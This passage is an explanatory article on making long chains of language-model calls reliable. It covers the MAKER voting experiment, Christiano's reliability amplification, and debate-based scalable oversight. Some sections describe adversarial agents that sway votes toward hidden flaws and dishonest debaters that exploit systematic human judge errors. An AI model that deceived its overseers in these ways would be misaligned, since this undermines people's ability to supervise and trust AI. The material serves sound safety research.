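Of the proprietary models tested, gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole task, although o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano cost the least per token. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that hosted it was less reliable. A much more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake, because it would still have needed over a million calls.

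Letting each call make many moves would not have saved money. A model that gets single moves right 99 per cent of the time produces an entirely correct list of 1,000 moves only about once in 23,000 attempts. The projected cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, whereas with one move per call it grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

### Errors that recur at the same step

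The calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate, so Meyerson and colleagues checked whether errors recurred at the same steps. In two runs over the same 10,000 random steps, no step was wrong both times. This rules out a model that always repeats its mistakes, but it is only weak evidence against one that sometimes does. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the first run would contain only about ten errors. Even if each had a one-in-four chance of recurring, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing no repeats.

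If errors were independent and all steps equally difficult, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Accuracy fell to around 90 per cent for answers longer than about 700 tokens. In one of these, the model misread which disks it could move, found three possible moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is misformatted or exceeds 750 tokens, and makes another call. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

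Some steps remained difficult, and step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some calls read one peg's list backwards, treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these calls added disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. The program counted these as two different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move. In extra calls made after the decision, the right answer kept increasing its lead.

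A single step can determine whether the whole task succeeds. If model calls get one step right only 60 per cent of the time, and all the wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by three votes gives the wrong answer 23 per cent of the time.

### What made the puzzle suitable for voting

Each step of the puzzle has exactly one right answer, so correct calls return identical text, and a simple program can count the matches. The prompt supplies the strategy, and each call needs only the previous move and the current position, however long the task has run. The steps are also so similar that the error rate on a sample is a good estimate of the rate on the rest. The researchers could measure the sample's error rate because they already knew the right answers.

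A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, so the task doesn't need a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and used the puzzle to test whether a long series of calls can be reliable. Cognizant's account of its lab's work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the result as executing a known plan and leaves planning as the next step.

A first experiment in that direction used gpt-4.1-mini to multiply large numbers. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. Further calls solved the smaller problems and proposed ways to combine the results, again subject to votes. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. For voting on proposals to work, the voting calls must pick a good proposal more often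 than not, but no two calls need to write the same thing.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a similar system for business tasks and explicitly assumes that calls with different random seeds err independently and that each call is more likely right than wrong. The first assumption is reasonable for a fixed prompt. The second may fail on some prompts, and the proposed remedy is to divide those tasks further or give them to a better model. But the votes alone may not be enough to identify those prompts.

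### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using repetition to make AI systems safer, as part of a larger scheme for building a capable AI from weaker ones that people can trust. The scheme uses capability amplification, in which many calls to a fast, weak agent work together as a slower but more capable one. Developers then train a new fast agent to imitate this combined agent, and repeat the process.

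Errors accumulate in this scheme as they do in any long task. If each round combines ten decisions, the chance of failure grows about tenfold per round, so a chance of one in a million becomes more than one in two after six rounds. Reliability amplification is meant to reduce the chance of failure again between rounds.

The scheme concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Christiano models an imperfect agent as one that follows a benign policy with probability $1-e$ and an adversarial policy with probability $e$. The goal is to use several such agents to build a policy of similar ability that is adversarial with a much smaller probability.

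For a single decision, the method has four steps:

1. Draw three agents independently.
2. Let them discuss the decision, then have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent vote for all the proposals it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Two or three of the agents are adversarial with probability $3e^2-2e^3$, and Christiano accepts that the method fails in that case. Exactly one is adversarial with probability $3e(1-e)^2$, which is much more common. Let $q$ be the probability that the bad proposal wins against two benign agents. The method then fails with probability

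$$3e(1-e)^2\,q + 3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

For $e=0.01$, choosing among the three proposals at random ($q=1/3$) gives a failure rate of about 1 per cent, no better than a single agent. If the benign agents always recognized each other's proposals, $q$ would be zero and the failure rate would be 0.03 per cent. With $q=0.1$, the failure rate is 0.32 per cent.

If $q$ is not zero, each round of the method multiplies a small failure rate by about $3q$, whereas an ordinary three-way vote roughly squares it and multiplies the result by three. Repeating the method on its own results can still make failure as rare as desired, but it takes many more agents. Reducing a failure rate of 1 per cent to below one in a million takes two rounds and nine agents if $q=0$, but eight rounds and 6,561 agents if $q=0.1$.

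Voting on a series of decisions is harder than voting on a single one. Three benign agents might each have a good long-term plan, and voting for one agent's first action commits the group to that agent's plan. If that agent then fails, the other two may not know how to continue. Christiano says the agents must therefore develop a shared plan that any of them can follow.

### Differences from redundant computation

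Engineers have long protected computers from faults by computing a result three times and taking the majority answer. Christiano gives three reasons why this is harder to do with agents.

Redundant computation relies on having one correct result, but an agent may have many good options. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. A single agent is right 99 per cent of the time, but no answer is more likely than any other, so voting doesn't help. The error can't fall below 1 per cent unless the agents with good answers can agree on one of them.

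The agents must also have similar abilities. In a discussion between two humans and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably have far more influence than its one vote gives it. Even if it couldn't get its own proposal accepted, it might persuade the others to prefer whichever of their two proposals had a hidden flaw. The probability that at least one of three agents is adversarial is about $3e$, so using three agents instead of one could triple the risk.

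Finally, discussion takes time that each agent could have spent on the decision itself. Reliability amplification therefore makes the group less capable, and the full scheme works only if capability amplification more than makes up for this. Suppose that one round of capability amplification raises ability by $C$ and multiplies the failure rate by $F$, while one round of reliability amplification lowers ability by $c$ and divides the failure rate by $f$. Cancelling the increase in failures takes $\log F/\log f$ rounds, so the scheme makes progress only if

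$$C > c\,\frac{\log F}{\log f}.$$

If capability amplification makes failure ten times as likely and $q=0.1$, compensating takes about 1.9 rounds of reliability amplification. Christiano considered it plausible, but not certain, that some procedure would meet this condition.

### When failure depends on the input

One reader objected that the method assumes a small probability of failure on every input. If an agent is very likely to fail on certain questions, voting makes failure on those questions even more likely. Christiano replied that a benign policy must, by definition, be benign on all inputs.

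In the table of inputs and coin strings, this means that at most a proportion $e$ of the columns contain any crosses. This is stronger than requiring crosses in at most a proportion $e$ of each row, because different rows could have their crosses in different columns. The reader also asked how such a failure could arise, since one would expect an agent to go wrong in response to a particular input.

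If failures do depend on the input, voting can make them more frequent even when the average failure rate is low, as with the mixture of easy and hard questions. A policy that fails 70 per cent of the time on one input in a hundred, and never on the others, fails 0.7 per cent of the time on average. A three-way majority vote raises this to 0.78 per cent.

Another reader pointed out that combining three identical agents is useless. This is a serious problem if the chance of being adversarial comes from training. If 1 per cent of training runs produce an adversarial model, three copies of one trained model are either all benign or all adversarial. The training run acts like a shared random seed, so the group still fails 1 per cent of the time. Independent agents would have to come from separate training runs, and even those could share a flaw caused by the same data.

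Christiano treats inputs that cause failure as a separate problem, security amplification, which aims to make such inputs harder to find. How hard they are to find matters more than how common they are, because an attacker or a powerful search might look for them.

His suggested method, meta-execution, divides an input into small pieces so that no single agent sees all of it. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". A separate agent could read each word, and others could work out the meaning of the sentence by asking those agents questions, without seeing the phrase itself. If the agents also chose their own wording partly at random, an attacker could not easily make them produce the phrase. The phrase might still come up by chance, but with a small probability that depends on the agents' random choices. Reliability amplification could then reduce that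 probability.

Self-correction provably does the same for linear functions. There is no such proof for meta-execution, and Christiano later added that the method could not work on its own.

### Asking a judge repeatedly

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI work that is too long or difficult to check directly. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human decides which one wins. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the million-step experiment as an example of its theory of reliable networks, but excludes debate in general because a confident, persuasive argument can be wrong.

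*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses debate by modelling human judgment as an oracle, a black box that gives random yes-or-no answers. Each question has a fixed probability of "yes", and repeating the question produces a new, independent answer.

The debate concerns a long computation that consults the oracle along the way. Alice claims that the result is probably yes, and Bob disputes this. The computation proceeds one bit at a time:

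1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Copies of Alice and Bob that cannot communicate each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of their sum, compared with Alice's probability, determines the bit. If either number is truly random, so is the fractional part, so neither side can control the bit alone.
3. Bob may object, which ends the debate. The verifier then puts the disputed question to the oracle many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's probability. Alice loses if the two differ by too much.
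4. If Bob never objects, the last bit decides the debate.

The judge therefore has to examine only one step, however long the computation is. The number of times the verifier must ask about that step depends on a constant $K$, which measures how sensitive the final result is to the oracle's probabilities. If no probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than $K$ times that amount. The number of queries grows as $K^2$ but not with the length of the computation. It can still be very large. For $K=1$, the published protocol must detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability, and it uses about 20 million queries. (A version of the theorem that a computer has checked in Lean uses different constants.)

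An honest debater who is right wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the opponent does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that repeating the whole debate and taking the majority result can increase this probability. Since 3/5 is 1/10 above 1/2, by Hoeffding's bound, 691 debates held one after another reduce the error probability to at most one in a million.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice excludes a study and states that a human would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see a flaw. Adding raters gives a more accurate estimate of how often people see a flaw, but that doesn't establish whether the study has one.

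The raters must also be independent. Asking the same person again helps little, because someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong on some questions.

### Errors that the judges share

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic mistakes in supervising AI. They reanalysed earlier experiments in which simple methods of supervision had seemed to work, and found that the evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

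Debate makes these errors more dangerous, because the debaters can influence which question the judge has to answer. If human judges are wrong about 1 per cent of steps, they are wrong about roughly ten steps in a 1,000-step argument. A dishonest debater who can find one of those steps may win by disputing it.

Benjamin Hilton and Irving consider what to do about this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, published in May 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute. They point out that repeating questions can overcome random variation in human answers, but overcoming systematic error requires asking *different* questions. They assume that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

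Their proposal requires an argument to withstand such errors. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may pick up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all the questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim withstands every set of errors within that limit.

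An argument that depends on one question always fails this test, because Bob can include that question in his set. A claim about one value of a linear function can pass, because randomly chosen pairs of other values also determine the answer. It is much less clear whether enough of the questions people care about have similar support from other questions.

The meaning of "a fraction of questions" also depends on which questions are counted. People may be right about 99 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might ask unusual questions, nearly all of which belong to the remaining 1 per cent. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly.

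Bob also cannot write down his set, because there are too many possible questions. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the program restores Cliff to the saved state and asks him whether the question belongs to the set. This keeps the set fixed, and testing Cliff on random questions shows whether the set is too large. But Cliff must anticipate at the start which questions will matter later, and Hilton and Irving do not know how to solve this problem.

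One of two objections from readers was that nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for questions without known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Developers could also raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This sets $\varepsilon$ by what the system can tolerate, and the true error rate may be higher.

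The second objection was that Bob may have too much power. Suppose the question is whether a particular program ever stops, and the oracle answers such questions about all programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to this one, so Bob can change the oracle's answers for all the relevant ones. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

Another approach is to measure human errors directly. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling judges with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people can tell two cases apart and how strongly they tend to favour one answer. Repetition can make up for a weak ability to tell the cases apart, but not for a bias strong enough to make the wrong answer more likely.

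The same problem arises when AI agents do the checking. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that agents that share weights, data and training may make more strongly correlated errors than human researchers. They add that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Correlated errors make unanimous approval weaker evidence, as in the earlier example of five models checking a program. If a shared blind spot makes all the agents miss the danger in 5 per cent of unsafe AI systems, unanimous approval is at most 20 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, however many agents agree.
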